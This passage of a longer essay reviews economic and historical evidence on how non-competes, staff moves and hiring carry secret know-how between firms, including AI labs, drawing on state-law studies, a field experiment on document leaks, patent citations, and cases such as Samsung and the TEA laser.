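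Several leading AI labs began as venture-backed companies in a young field, so the larger effects probably describe them better than the averages do. But the estimates of job moves call for some caution.

### Where the two teams disagree

Johnson and colleagues estimate that inventors' job moves fell by only 3.5%, about a ninth of the 31% just quoted. The two teams counted different moves. Reinmuth and Rockall counted moves within one state and one industry, which are the moves that non-competes target. In their 2024 draft, about 0.5% of inventors made such a move in a year, and an average tightening of the law reduced this by about 0.1 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues counted every change of employer. About 8% of their inventors changed employer each year, so a 3.5% fall is nearly 0.3 percentage points, a larger absolute drop than Reinmuth and Rockall found.

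Patent records also exaggerate the effect. Researchers see a move only when someone patents at one firm and later at another, so a law that reduces patenting also hides moves. To measure this, Johnson and colleagues simulated job changes for the people in their data at a constant rate of 8% a year and checked how many would have shown up in the patent record. Fewer did after states tightened their laws. This distortion accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in recorded moves, and the researchers subtracted it. The corrected figure was almost the same as the result from Census data, which track job changes in high-technology industries without relying on patents.

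Reinmuth and Rockall use the share of inventors who move instead of the number of moves, which may reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The 31% and 64% are therefore better read as upper estimates.

The teams also differ on new firms. Johnson and colleagues found that after an average tightening of non-compete law, openings of new business premises in high-technology industries fell by 3.1%, and the number of jobs they created fell by 7.0%. The effect on patents was about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant effect on applications to register new businesses, and only a small one on patents by newly founded firms. Their registration data start in 2004 and cover nearly every kind of business, so they could easily fail to show a modest drop among technology start-ups. Both teams found that established firms patented much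 less, so a shortage of start-ups can't be the main reason patenting fell.

The two studies also differ on what happens across state lines. If inventors moved to a freer state and invented the same things there, the country would lose no inventions. Johnson and colleagues compared technologies by how much of their earlier patenting took place in states that later tightened their law. They estimate that an average tightening in every state would cut a technology's patents by 23%, more than the 18% drop they find within a single state. They also found that when one state tightened its law, patenting fell in other states where the same companies had inventors. Reinmuth and Rockall looked only for effects from inventors moving between states and found no significant ones. The two results are compatible, because a tighter law could keep ideas from reaching other states even if no inventors move.

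The lack of migration is harder to reconcile with the Michigan study. But Michigan went from a full ban on non-competes to ordinary enforcement, while most later changes were much smaller and gave inventors less reason to leave.

### Do employers need the protection?

Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman defended non-competes in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020). According to Johnson and colleagues, the paper's argument rests on hold-up. A firm that pays for research risks losing the benefit when an employee demands more money or takes the results elsewhere, so it invests less if it can't bind its staff with non-competes. Barnett and Sichelman also argued that problems in the existing studies made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

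Johnson and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to the second objection. They used the full record of legal changes, tested whether patents were a fair measure of invention, and checked whether inventive work had merely moved to other states. Their results partly support Barnett and Sichelman on hold-up. After an average tightening of the law, listed companies raised their research spending relative to their assets by 10.4%, but their patents fell by 27%.

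Patents may not capture any benefit of non-competes, especially at AI labs, which put much of their research into models and keep the details secret. But productivity should also reflect improvements that firms never patent, and Reinmuth and Rockall report that the productivity of listed companies fell by about 6% in the five years after a state tightened enforcement.

The doctrine of inevitable disclosure provides a separate test because it doesn't depend on a signed non-compete. *A Spanner in the Works* (Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle, 2022; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025) studied firms before and after their states adopted the doctrine. The study covers 1977 to 2011, during which 21 states adopted it and six later dropped it, according to ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*. Firms increased capital spending by 3.5%, but Kannan and colleagues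 found no increase in research spending, which the doctrine was supposed to encourage.

In their model, young workers also demand higher starting pay in these states because they expect smaller raises once they can't easily leave. This is the reverse of Møen's finding that technical staff accept lower pay early in their careers.

Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, found that the inevitable disclosure doctrine reduced innovation. Their evidence suggested that this was because firms relied more on secrecy and inventors had less reason to impress other employers with good patents. They found no support for the idea that innovation fell because inventors moved less and so combined fewer ideas. If the same is true of non-competes, a fall in patents after a state tightens its law is weaker evidence that know-how stayed inside firms. The changes in citations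 still suggest that know-how spread more slowly, but they don't show how much of the fall in patents this explains.

### Who gets the people who move

In *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance*, He and Wintoki (2026) found that when states made non-competes harder to enforce, the more productive inventors moved towards the more productive firms. The gap between strong and weak firms widened in industries that rely on skilled staff. If the same pattern held in AI, know-how would flow mostly towards the labs that already lead. A safety method that depends on tacit knowledge could then reach the top few labs quickly and the others late. Some dangerous insights would also stay out of weaker labs, at least for a while.

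A strict law can also waste what people know. Mueller (2022) found that inventors who changed industry because of non-competes became 30% less productive, while those who changed industry for other reasons became 16% more productive. A safety researcher who had to spend a year outside AI would keep her old lab's secrets from its rivals, but she would do little safety research that year.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

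The formula for the life of a secret gives a rough estimate of how such changes in mobility would affect how long a lab keeps a secret. The table starts from the earlier example, in which 50 people know a secret, 10% of them leave for a rival each year, and each departure has a 30% chance of leading the rival to use what that person knows. It then reduces departures by the percentages for Michigan, for the average state in Reinmuth and Rockall's summary, and for venture-backed firms. The last column also assumes that outsiders make the same discovery once a year on average.

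| Fall in moves to rivals | Chance it is still secret after one year | Median life, no rediscovery | Median life, with rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 5.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 20% | 30% | 6.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 31% | 36% | 8.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 64% | 58% | 15.4 months | 5.4 months |

A fall in departures as large as Michigan's adds about six weeks to the secret's median life, or about two weeks if outsiders are working on the same problem. If they are, even the largest estimate adds only about two months. Cutting the number of people who know the secret to a tenth, as in the earlier example, extends its median life more than any of these changes in the law.

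These figures are based on the assumption that AI researchers respond to the law as inventors did, which the state studies can't establish. Those studies count patents, which are public, whereas an AI lab's most valuable knowledge may never appear in one. A patent citation shows that one invention drew on another, but not that an engineer told her new colleagues something her old employer wanted to keep secret. A randomised trial that released some workers from their non-competes comes closer to testing for such leaks.

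The studies also measure effects over five or ten years, while a lab may care whether a technique stays secret until its next model is ready. They count every lost invention as a harm. That is reasonable for most patents and for safety methods, but a law that slowed the spread of a dangerous insight would do some good.

There is also little direct evidence from California, where many of the labs are. Johnson and colleagues left the state out of their main estimate because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state offered a fair comparison. Its law barely changed in those years anyway. When they added California and the two other states they had omitted, the estimated effect was, if anything, larger.

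The biggest gap in this evidence is that these economists studied changes much smaller than a complete ban. Reinmuth and Rockall warn that their method can't show whether large changes have proportionally larger effects than small ones. Their average change was 0.09 on the index, while a ban would take a state in the middle of their sample from 0.59 to zero. If the effect in their draft held over that whole range, such a state would end up with about two and a half times as many patents, which is hard to believe. Michigan and Hawaii are better guides to a full ban, because both switched between banning and allowing non-competes, at least for technology workers. Job moves in those two states changed by between about a tenth and a fifth.

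## A field experiment that found movement without leakage

The state studies had to infer the flow of know-how from patents, because economists can't usually observe what people pass on to a new employer. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) set up a job change they could observe. They gave some workers at one firm a non-compete and others none, had a competitor offer both groups work, and recorded who handed over the first firm's confidential documents. Non-competes kept people from working for the competitor, but the researchers found no sign that removing the non-competes led to more leaks.

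### Two firms and fourteen thousand offers

Both firms invest money for wealthy clients, and each manages between $1 billion and $10 billion. In 2023 the first, which the paper calls Firm A, invited 13,851 freelance recruiters to read eight applications for an investment associate post and recommend whom to interview. It offered either $25 or $60 an hour, chosen at random, for at most one hour.

Every contract included a confidentiality agreement, but a third had no non-compete. Another third had a non-compete on page seven of eight, where Firm A had put it in earlier contracts. For the rest, Firm A announced the clause in its first message, printed it on page one and asked for a separate signature. The clause barred recruiters from working for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months, in fields including finance, technology and healthcare. This was restrictive for an hour's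 work, but the researchers list dozens of comparable cases, including a three-year non-compete for an unpaid intern.

About 1,650 recruiters finished the task. Just under four weeks later, Firm B offered them $27 or $62 an hour, again at random, to help fill a very similar post. To show their interest, they had to send in one or two good candidates. They could search for new people or break their confidentiality agreement by sending the résumés Firm A had given them.

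About four weeks later, Firm A wrote to remind the recruiters of what they had signed and told them, "We will monitor your compliance". Firm B then repeated its interest. Firm A had promised the researchers that it would never sue anyone over either agreement.

### Who moved

Before the reminder, the non-compete had no detectable effect on movement. About 64% of the recruiters without a non-compete had an open contract with Firm B, and those who had signed one were at least as likely to have such a contract.

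After the reminder, the figure for recruiters without a non-compete was 39%. Signing a prominent clause lowered it by about 12 percentage points, and signing a hidden one by about 20. Among everyone who received Firm A's original offer, movement to Firm B was 36% lower with a prominent clause and 52% lower with a hidden one than with no clause. Removing a prominent clause would therefore increase movement by about 56%, and removing a hidden one by about 108%, although the paper's abstract gives these increases as 36% and 52%.

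The hidden clause probably had the larger effect because few people had noticed it. Half of those who opened that version of the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page. The prominent clause had already put off some recruiters who took it seriously, so those who signed may have doubted that Firm A would enforce it.

Non-competes also reduced recruiters' combined earnings from the two firms, by 12% if the clause was hidden and 17% if it was prominent. Recruiters with a hidden clause lost money mainly by turning down Firm B, while the prominent clause led more people to turn down Firm A. Those who signed got no extra pay for it. In a final phase, Firm A released people from their non-competes early, in random order, and those released were about 20% more likely to apply for another competing job.

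The earnings result may not hold for AI researchers. The sums were tiny, averaging about $54 for a recruiter who worked for Firm A without a non-compete. *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure* (Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, 2026) found that in the four years after American workers signed non-competes, wages grew more slowly for signers with little education but faster for highly educated ones.

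### Why a letter was enough

American workers in general describe similar reactions. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2018), in *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, analysed a 2014 survey of 11,505 people. Of those with a non-compete who had turned down an offer from a competitor, 41% said the clause was a factor. The question covered only refused offers, so the share of all competitors' offers that fail because of a non-compete must be lower than the roughly 40% reported in the abstract.

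Two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs, but 41% of those with more than a bachelor's degree said it had affected at least one.

Competitors did not seem to avoid people with non-competes. In the survey, these people received more offers from competitors than people without non-competes did, perhaps because employers use the clauses for staff whom rivals want. If competitors are not deterred, non-competes reduce movement mostly because employees turn down offers.

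Employees who were certain that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were 54 percentage points more likely to cite it as a reason for refusing an offer. Actual state law made almost no difference. Among employees whose employer knew about the offer, those it had reminded of the clause were 39 points more likely to cite it. The survey can't establish that the reminders caused the refusals, but the experiment makes this more plausible.

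Even a void clause can therefore keep people from changing jobs. The published version of the survey study, *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020), reports that people in states that do not enforce non-competes often cite them when refusing job offers. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable clauses are valid. People changed their beliefs and plans when told what the law was, but the clause still seemed to affect their decisions about new jobs.

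In the experiment, too, a recruiter's home-state law made no meaningful difference to movement. This evidence is weaker because every contract specified Florida law, and Florida enforces such clauses.

If AI researchers respond as other employees did, the notices California required about void non-competes removed only part of the deterrent. But researchers may well respond less, since a rival that wants someone badly enough will have its lawyers explain the law to her. In London, a reminder from Google could make a DeepMind researcher wait, even if a court would not have enforced her non-compete.

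### What counted as a leak

Cowgill and colleagues counted a leak when a recruiter sent Firm B at least one of Firm A's résumés. They had slightly altered the wording of each résumé so they could tell a copy from one the recruiter had found independently. Every match was a copy. They counted recruiters who never worked for Firm B as not having leaked.

Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 33 experts to predict how many recruiters would leak.

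| Contract with Firm A | Leaked before the reminder | Experts' forecast | Leaked after the reminder | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No non-compete | 4.3% | 37.9% | 0.4% | 25.3% |
| Prominent non-compete | 4.4% | 27.3% | 1.2% | 21.4% |
| Hidden non-compete | 5.4% | 37.3% | 1.4% | 21.5% |

Leaks were rare, and slightly more common among people with non-competes, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experts had expected leaks to be common and a prominent non-compete to reduce them.

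Cowgill and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even small effects, which is fair in percentage points but not as a proportion of leaks. One of their main estimates, for people who signed a prominent clause, has a 95% confidence interval from a 1.5-point fall in the share who leak to a rise of about 3 points. Only about 4% of people leak anything, so the experiment can't exclude an effect that would prevent more than a third of leaks.

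The timing is a bigger problem. A non-compete is supposed to prevent leaks by preventing moves, but in this experiment it prevented moves only after the reminder. By then there were almost no leaks left to prevent, with only 0.4% of the group without a non-compete, or two or three people, leaking. This may be because the reminder also repeated the duty of confidentiality to everyone, or because the people willing to send Firm A's résumés had already done so.

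The low rate of leaks before the reminder is more informative than the comparison between contracts. Most of the recruiters had agreed to work for a competitor, had the files and could have saved effort by using them, yet only about one in twenty did. The researchers suggest that confidentiality agreements alone can protect secrets of this sort. They may be right, but every recruiter had signed one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the agreement from that of ordinary honesty.

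Before the reminder, offering recruiters $62 an hour instead of $27 raised their chance of leaking by nearly four percentage points, about as much as the average leak rate. Recruiters presumably tried harder to win the better-paid job, even though Firm B was paying for their time and never asked for Firm A's documents.

### From résumés to AI know-how

Like the contracts a Californian AI lab can use, Firm A's contract without a non-compete required confidentiality but let people join a rival. The experiment shows that under such a contract, many people can move to a competitor while few of them hand over confidential files. Staff turnover alone is therefore poor evidence that secrets are leaving. Anyone who argues that staff moves spread secrets also needs to estimate how often a move leads to a leak.

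The earlier formula for the life of a secret includes q, the chance that a rival uses what a new recruit knows. The examples so far set q at 0.3. Among recruiters without a non-compete who joined Firm B before the reminder, about 5% leaked a résumé, which suggests a q of 0.05 for files of this kind. If 50 people know a secret and 10% of them leave for rivals each year, lowering q to 0.05 raises the chance of keeping it for a year from 22% to 78%, and its median life from 5.5 months to 2.8 years. If outsiders also make the same discovery once a year on average, the median life rises only from 3.3 months to 6.7 months.

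A q of 0.05 is plausible for an AI lab's files, because an engineer who copies them knows she is breaking her agreement. She also has more to lose than a freelancer with an hour's work at stake, and her old lab can afford to sue.

The experiment did not measure whether tacit knowledge spread. A recruiter who told Firm B how much Firm A paid, or what it looked for in a candidate, would not have counted as leaking. Recruiters also had little to absorb in an hour of reading applications. A researcher who avoids approaches that failed at her old lab helps her new employer without copying anything, and she may not think of this as disclosure. For know-how like this, q could be much closer to one.

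Her new colleagues will also ask for her help. Firm B wanted good candidates and didn't care where they came from, while a rival lab may hire a researcher because her old team solved a problem its own team hasn't. She will meet that problem repeatedly over months or years, whereas the recruiters had one small task.

The effect of pay on leaks is another reason for caution. A difference of $35 an hour was enough to change behaviour, and offers to leading AI researchers can run to millions of dollars. The estimate should not be extrapolated linearly to such sums, because a rich offer also gives a researcher more to lose if she is caught. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect the leak rate to stay at 5% when the secret is very valuable to the new employer.

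Even 5% may be too high for a dangerous capability insight, because one leak can be enough. If 14 people with the same file move to rivals and each has an independent 5% chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is about half. An insight that fits in a sentence is even harder to contain, because altered wording can't be used to trace its source.

A low leak rate hinders the spread of safety methods. If AI engineers are as scrupulous about files as most of these recruiters were, the written details of an unpublished test for dangerous behaviour will stay at the old lab unless it decides to publish them. The new lab will get only what the engineer remembers and feels free to use.

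## What patents show about knowledge carried by individual inventors

A researcher who changes labs may keep using what she remembers from her old job for years, and patents let economists trace some of this. The studies of state law used patents mainly to count inventions and job moves. The citations in a company's patents also roughly indicate whether it has used a recruit's earlier ideas.

### Citations as evidence of borrowed knowledge

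A patent lists earlier patents as "prior art", to separate what its inventor has added from what already existed. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know about, and the patent examiner may add more. In 1993 Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson used these lists to trace how knowledge spreads. *Gone But Not Forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2003) describes and adapts their method. For each patent that cites an invention, the researchers pick a control patent from the same technical class and about the same date that does not cite the invention. If the citing patents come from the inventor's own city more often than the controls do, knowledge probably travels more easily within the city. Without the controls, medical-device inventors in Boston would seem to learn from each other merely because Boston has many of them.

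Citations are noisy evidence. An examiner may add a patent the inventor has never seen, and some examiners have favourites that they cite because these explain the technology well. Companies also cite patents to avoid lawsuits, and sometimes leave one out for strategic reasons. Jaffe and colleagues surveyed inventors and found that citations did indicate communication, but with a fair amount of noise. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, accept citations as a reasonable measure in large samples, where much of the noise should average out.

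A citation also doesn't show how the knowledge travelled. Singh and Agrawal compare patent citations to a doctoral student's citations of an adviser's papers, which show that the student has built on the adviser's ideas even if he learned them by working in the same lab. Anyone can read a granted patent, so if a company cites one much more often after hiring its inventor, she has presumably brought something that the text did not supply, such as the tacit knowledge needed to use the idea or the news that it was worth using.

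### Engineers in the chip industry

The first studies of this kind looked at semiconductors, where engineers patent heavily and often change jobs. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important chip inventions. Knowledge stayed local only in regions where patent holders often moved between neighbouring firms, particularly Silicon Valley. That fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge with them. But engineers there may also meet socially more often, and comparing regions can't easily separate the two explanations.

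Following individual engineers gives more direct evidence. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) is a study of people who had patented at an American chip company and later at a Korean or Taiwanese one. A name search found 78 probable matches, and 28 remained after each career was checked. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations, which pointed to their old American employers significantly more often than matched controls did. The engineers did not cite other firms in their old region significantly more than expected. They seem to have carried their old employer's knowledge much more than the general knowledge of a region such as Silicon Valley, although 28 people are too few to rule out a modest regional effect.

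These results show that engineers keep using what they learned in their old jobs. Learning by hiring means that the new employer also gains knowledge beyond the recruit's own work. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, a companion study of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found that a move was most likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when she worked outside the firm's core technology.

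If AI labs are similar, a specialist in testing models for dangerous behaviour would transfer more know-how to a lab with little experience of such testing and no settled method than to one with a mature testing team. The same should hold for dangerous insights, so a lab with no experience of biological capabilities, for example, might learn the most from a single recruit who has some.

### Before and after a hire

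Early studies mostly compared citations after the move, which exaggerates the effect of hiring. Good inventors produce patents that many firms cite, and they also get more job offers. In *Markets for Inventors*, Palomeras and Melero (2010) found that the quality of IBM inventors' work was one of the drivers of their moves. A firm may also recruit someone because it was already interested in her subject.

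Singh and Agrawal dealt with much of this problem by comparing the years before and after a move, as the event studies did for changes in state law. Suppose an engineer patents an invention at firm A in 1985 and joins firm B in 1990. Singh and Agrawal would count how often B cites that patent in each of the 12 years after 1985. They would also count B's citations to a control patent with the same application year and technical class, whose inventor works at another firm and does not change employer. The control allows for the possibility that B was moving into this technology anyway.

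They applied this to 3,976 single-inventor patents by people who later moved, all filed between 1981 and 1990, and to an equal number of controls. The table shows how many times a year, on average, the hiring firm cited each patent.

| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

Firms were already citing their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the controls, so comparing the two figures only after the move would wrongly credit that gap to hiring. Subtracting the change for controls from the change for recruits leaves an increase of 0.0246 citations a year. After allowing for the age of each patent, the calendar year and lasting differences between patents, Singh and Agrawal find an increase of 0.0283, or 202% of the rate before the move. The published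 version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), puts the increase at about 219%. By either estimate, the hiring firm uses the recruit's earlier ideas about three times as much as before.

That is a large increase on a very small base. At 0.0283 a year, a firm that hired someone with ten earlier patents would make about one additional citation to them every three and a half years. Many uses of an idea never lead to a patent, so the real effect on the firm's work could be much bigger, but the data can't show how much.

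Citations to recruits' patents had already begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move, which cast some doubt on the estimate. Singh and Agrawal therefore repeated the analysis with control patents that also resembled the recruit's patent in the inventor's experience and in how often the hiring firm and others had cited it before the move. They found such controls for only 2,543 of the patents. The early rise disappeared, and the estimated effect of the move was almost the same, at 0.0296.

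### How far the ideas spread inside the new firm

A firm can use a recruit's ideas without anyone else there learning them. Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning against speaking loosely of an organisation "learning" something, because the knowledge is in particular people's heads and may leave with them. Singh and Agrawal divided the additional citations by who made them.

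| Who made the additional citations | Citations a year per patent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or with co-inventors | 0.0135 | 46% |
| Her collaborators, on patents without her | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the firm | 0.0095 | 32% |

Nearly half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own earlier work. About a third came from people who had never shared a patent with her.

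Singh and Agrawal go too far in concluding that the recruit's share has nothing to do with learning. They counted a patent as hers even if she had co-inventors, who presumably learned something about the idea by working with her. Still, this is learning within a small group.

They also expected the recruit to matter less as her knowledge spread to others, but this happened very slowly. She made about half of the additional citations when she arrived and still made more than a third of citations to her old patents eight years later. A new employer that depends on her has to keep outbidding other firms, so much of the gain may go to her in pay.

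Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016), in *Learning by Hiring*, looked for similar effects in 94 American university departments of chemical engineering. They could track everyone who joined or left, including those whose moves patent records miss. New arrivals improved the research performance of existing staff, especially staff who had joined fairly recently and those in departments whose members often worked together. The benefit was smaller in departments with more diverse expertise. Some of the improvement may come from rivalry instead of learning, since academics compare themselves with productive new colleagues and may work harder as a result.

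Singh and Agrawal count only recruits who patent again after moving, which could bias the results in either direction. They may miss a recruit who becomes a manager and teaches her old methods to a whole department, or one who moves into sales and teaches nobody. The date of each move is also uncertain, because it could fall anywhere between the inventor's last patent at the old firm and the first at the new one. Singh and Agrawal used roughly the midpoint and dropped moves where the gap was longer than four years, which were about 30% of the total.

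Firms also didn't hire these inventors at random. A company that decided to pursue a narrow line of research could recruit an expert in it and start using her patents in the same year, without the hire causing that use. Singh and Agrawal can't rule this out and prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. But citations jump sharply at the time of the move, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for most of the effect.

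### Knowledge that flows back

An engineer who leaves often stays in touch with former colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues studied inventors who had patented in one North American metropolitan area, then moved to another and patented there in 1990. They traced where later citations to the 1990 patents came from, excluding citations by the inventors themselves and by their own companies. Citing patents were 50% more likely than control patents to come from the inventor's former area. About 3.4% of control patents came from there.

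They interpret this as the effect of friendships and working relationships that survive a move. This effect was about half as large as that of currently living in the same place. Relationships mattered proportionally most for knowledge that crossed technical fields. People in the same field can hear about new work at conferences or read it in journals, but someone outside the field may depend on knowing the inventor.

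Some of the 50% may reflect local specialisation rather than personal ties. The controls share only a broad technical class with the citing patents, a match Singh and Agrawal consider too coarse. An inventor's old city may specialise in the exact problem she works on, and its engineers would then cite her whether or not they knew her.

Companies that lose staff also seem to learn from the firms that hire those staff. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite another firm's patents after their employees moved there. The skills those employees took with them don't easily explain this, since the old employer had lost those skills. They attribute it to contacts between former colleagues, which can carry knowledge in both directions.

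A lab that loses a safety researcher may therefore find it easier to follow safety work at her new lab. The old lab then loses less when she leaves, and safety methods spread more easily. But contact between former colleagues can also spread dangerous insights, including from engineers who never change jobs. The earlier formula for the life of a secret omits these leaks because it counts only those from people who leave for a rival.

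### When the old employer has a reputation for suing

A company's reputation for suing over its patents appears to limit what its former staff pass on. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, studied lawsuits, inventors' moves and patent citations in the American semiconductor industry. When inventors left a company known for aggressive enforcement, the hiring firm's use of that company's knowledge increased less than it otherwise would have. The difference was greatest for young, entrepreneurial hiring firms, which presumably could least afford a long lawsuit.

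Firms that fear a lawsuit also have a reason to leave out citations that would reveal what they borrowed. Patent examiners can add the missing citations, which limits the problem, but concealment could still account for some of the apparent reduction in borrowing.

The result suggests that an employer can reduce leaks without stopping anyone from leaving. In the formula, a reputation for suing would lower q, the chance that a rival uses what a recruit knows, while a non-compete lowers m, the rate at which people leave. An AI lab would have more trouble building such a reputation around secret know-how, because secrets, unlike patents, leave no public record of what the owner claims. Fear of a lawsuit could also make an engineer as reluctant to rebuild her old lab's safety tests as to repeat its dangerous experiments.

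### Inventors who cross borders

Migration provides some of the best evidence on the knowledge people carry with them, because political events sometimes force them to move. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and many went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American patenting in the émigrés' chemical fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

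American firms had not picked these chemists' fields the way a company picks a recruit. But the émigrés might have chosen the United States because their subjects were growing there, so the economists repeated the comparison using the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they went, and again found a substantial increase. Most of it came from people new to these fields, and established American inventors did not become much more productive.

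This suggests that knowledge can also spread in a slower way that Singh and Agrawal could not observe. They tracked a new employer's citations to a recruit's old patents, so they would miss a student who takes up her subject, learns from her for years and then works somewhere else. A leading safety researcher who moves to another lab could have her largest effect through the people she trains, but this would take years, and AI methods may change completely in that time.

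People who move by choice also patent more afterwards. Marta Prato studied inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States, more of whom moved to the United States. In *The global race for talent*, forthcoming in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, she finds that migrants' patenting rose by 33% a year after they moved. A draft, Prato (2021), put the figure at 42%. The migrants kept working with inventors in the places they had left, though less often, and the draft found that their productivity gains made their collaborators more productive too.

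The 33% does not measure knowledge that migrants brought with them. They may have patented more because they had better equipment, more money or better colleagues, or because they moved when their careers were already going well. The continuing collaboration is more relevant because it gives knowledge a regular route back across the Atlantic. *Global Mobile Inventors*, a study of migrants' patents in many countries, likewise found that migrants passed on knowledge most effectively when they were well connected to local inventors, and that simply having them in the country was less useful.

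### One recruit or a whole team

The patent studies don't cover safety practices such as rules on when to release a model, because those aren't inventions. For safety methods, they suggest that a lab that hires one specialist gains her own work, and that a few people around her learn from her. For example, an engineer who built a rival's test for deceptive behaviour in models may have a version running within months of being hired. If she and two close colleagues are the only people who can tell a real warning from a faulty measurement, the lab can't rely on the test after they leave. Managers could reduce this risk by having her work with several teams, although that would take time from her own research.

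Even when an engineer's new colleagues learn little from her, this is much less of a safeguard if her knowledge is dangerous. An engineer who knows what sort of extra training makes a model good at hacking can use that knowledge herself. The model will have the ability even if nobody else at the lab understands how she trained it.

A team that moves together could bring more of a complicated method than one person could, because its members know different parts of it and are used to working with each other. Singh and Agrawal couldn't test this because they studied only patents with one inventor. The closest evidence comes from Samsung's entry into memory chips in 1983, which Song and colleagues reconstructed from interviews and earlier histories.

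Samsung licensed a chip design from the American firm Micron, which was reluctant to reveal any important know-how. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with experienced engineers, including several designers from Mostek and others from IBM, Intel, National Semiconductor and elsewhere. Some Korean companies paid such recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. The laboratory helped Samsung master the design and production process in six months, although competitors had predicted that it would need more than three years to produce the chip. Ten months later the laboratory had its own design for the next generation, which Song and colleagues report was rated better than the one Micron offered.

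The engineers don't deserve all the credit, because Samsung also spent heavily on research, and equipment makers gave it full technical support as the first buyer of their newest machines. Although the engineers didn't arrive as one team, there were enough of them to work on design and manufacturing together, and Samsung sent its own staff from Korea to train beside them. In 1989, 14 of its 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. Over time, engineers trained in Korea took over more of the key posts, so in this case the knowledge did spread beyond the people who brought it.

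Samsung later tried to keep its own knowledge from reaching rivals. When Hyundai tried to hire two of its key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked South Korea's president to intervene, and both engineers returned to Samsung. Some junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced technology still moved to Hyundai and LG, and Song and colleagues say they led the spread of that technology within Korea.

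## Historical cases of technical know-how that needed people to travel

Samsung worked from a licensed chip design, but it also hired engineers who had made such chips elsewhere. Sociologists and historians have studied similar transfers by visiting laboratories and interviewing the people who did the work. Their cases help show when a written description is enough to copy a technology and when someone who has done it before has to come and help.

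### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure and so delivered more power than earlier designs. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 but kept it secret until it announced the laser in 1970. Seven British laboratories then set out to build their own.

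For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. He traced 12 main transfers of information between laboratories. Four involved someone moving for an extended period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. The others relied on visits and phone calls, often repeated after a first attempt had failed.

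When Collins surveyed the British laboratories in the summer of 1971, about 18 months after the laser was announced, some were still building theirs. But someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Scientists left some details out of their papers on purpose. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for anyone else to do it. Laboratories that claimed to be open to visitors sometimes answered only the questions a visitor thought to ask.

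Other details were missing because the builders didn't know they mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed the property's role only because of his previous experience. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group never managed to make the electrodes. A second filed them roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

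People who knew all the details of the laser but had never built one couldn't teach others to build it. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from such a person. If AI is similar, an engineer who has run her old lab's test for deceptive behaviour could help a rival much more than a manager who has read every report about it.

Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument, a new experimental device with many details that nobody yet understood. The laboratories could also phone people who had succeeded, so they had little reason to persist with papers alone. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadian inventors in building the more advanced version, so experts elsewhere could work out much of it for themselves.

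### Nuclear weapons and lost knowledge

Know-how that exists only in people can disappear when they stop working. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapons design ended and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would, in a limited sense, have uninvented the bomb. A country that wanted one again would have to repeat some of the inventing instead of simply copying.

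An article in The Independent summarised part of the evidence. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project had expected that the main difficulty would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner even advised him against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because the design work there would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

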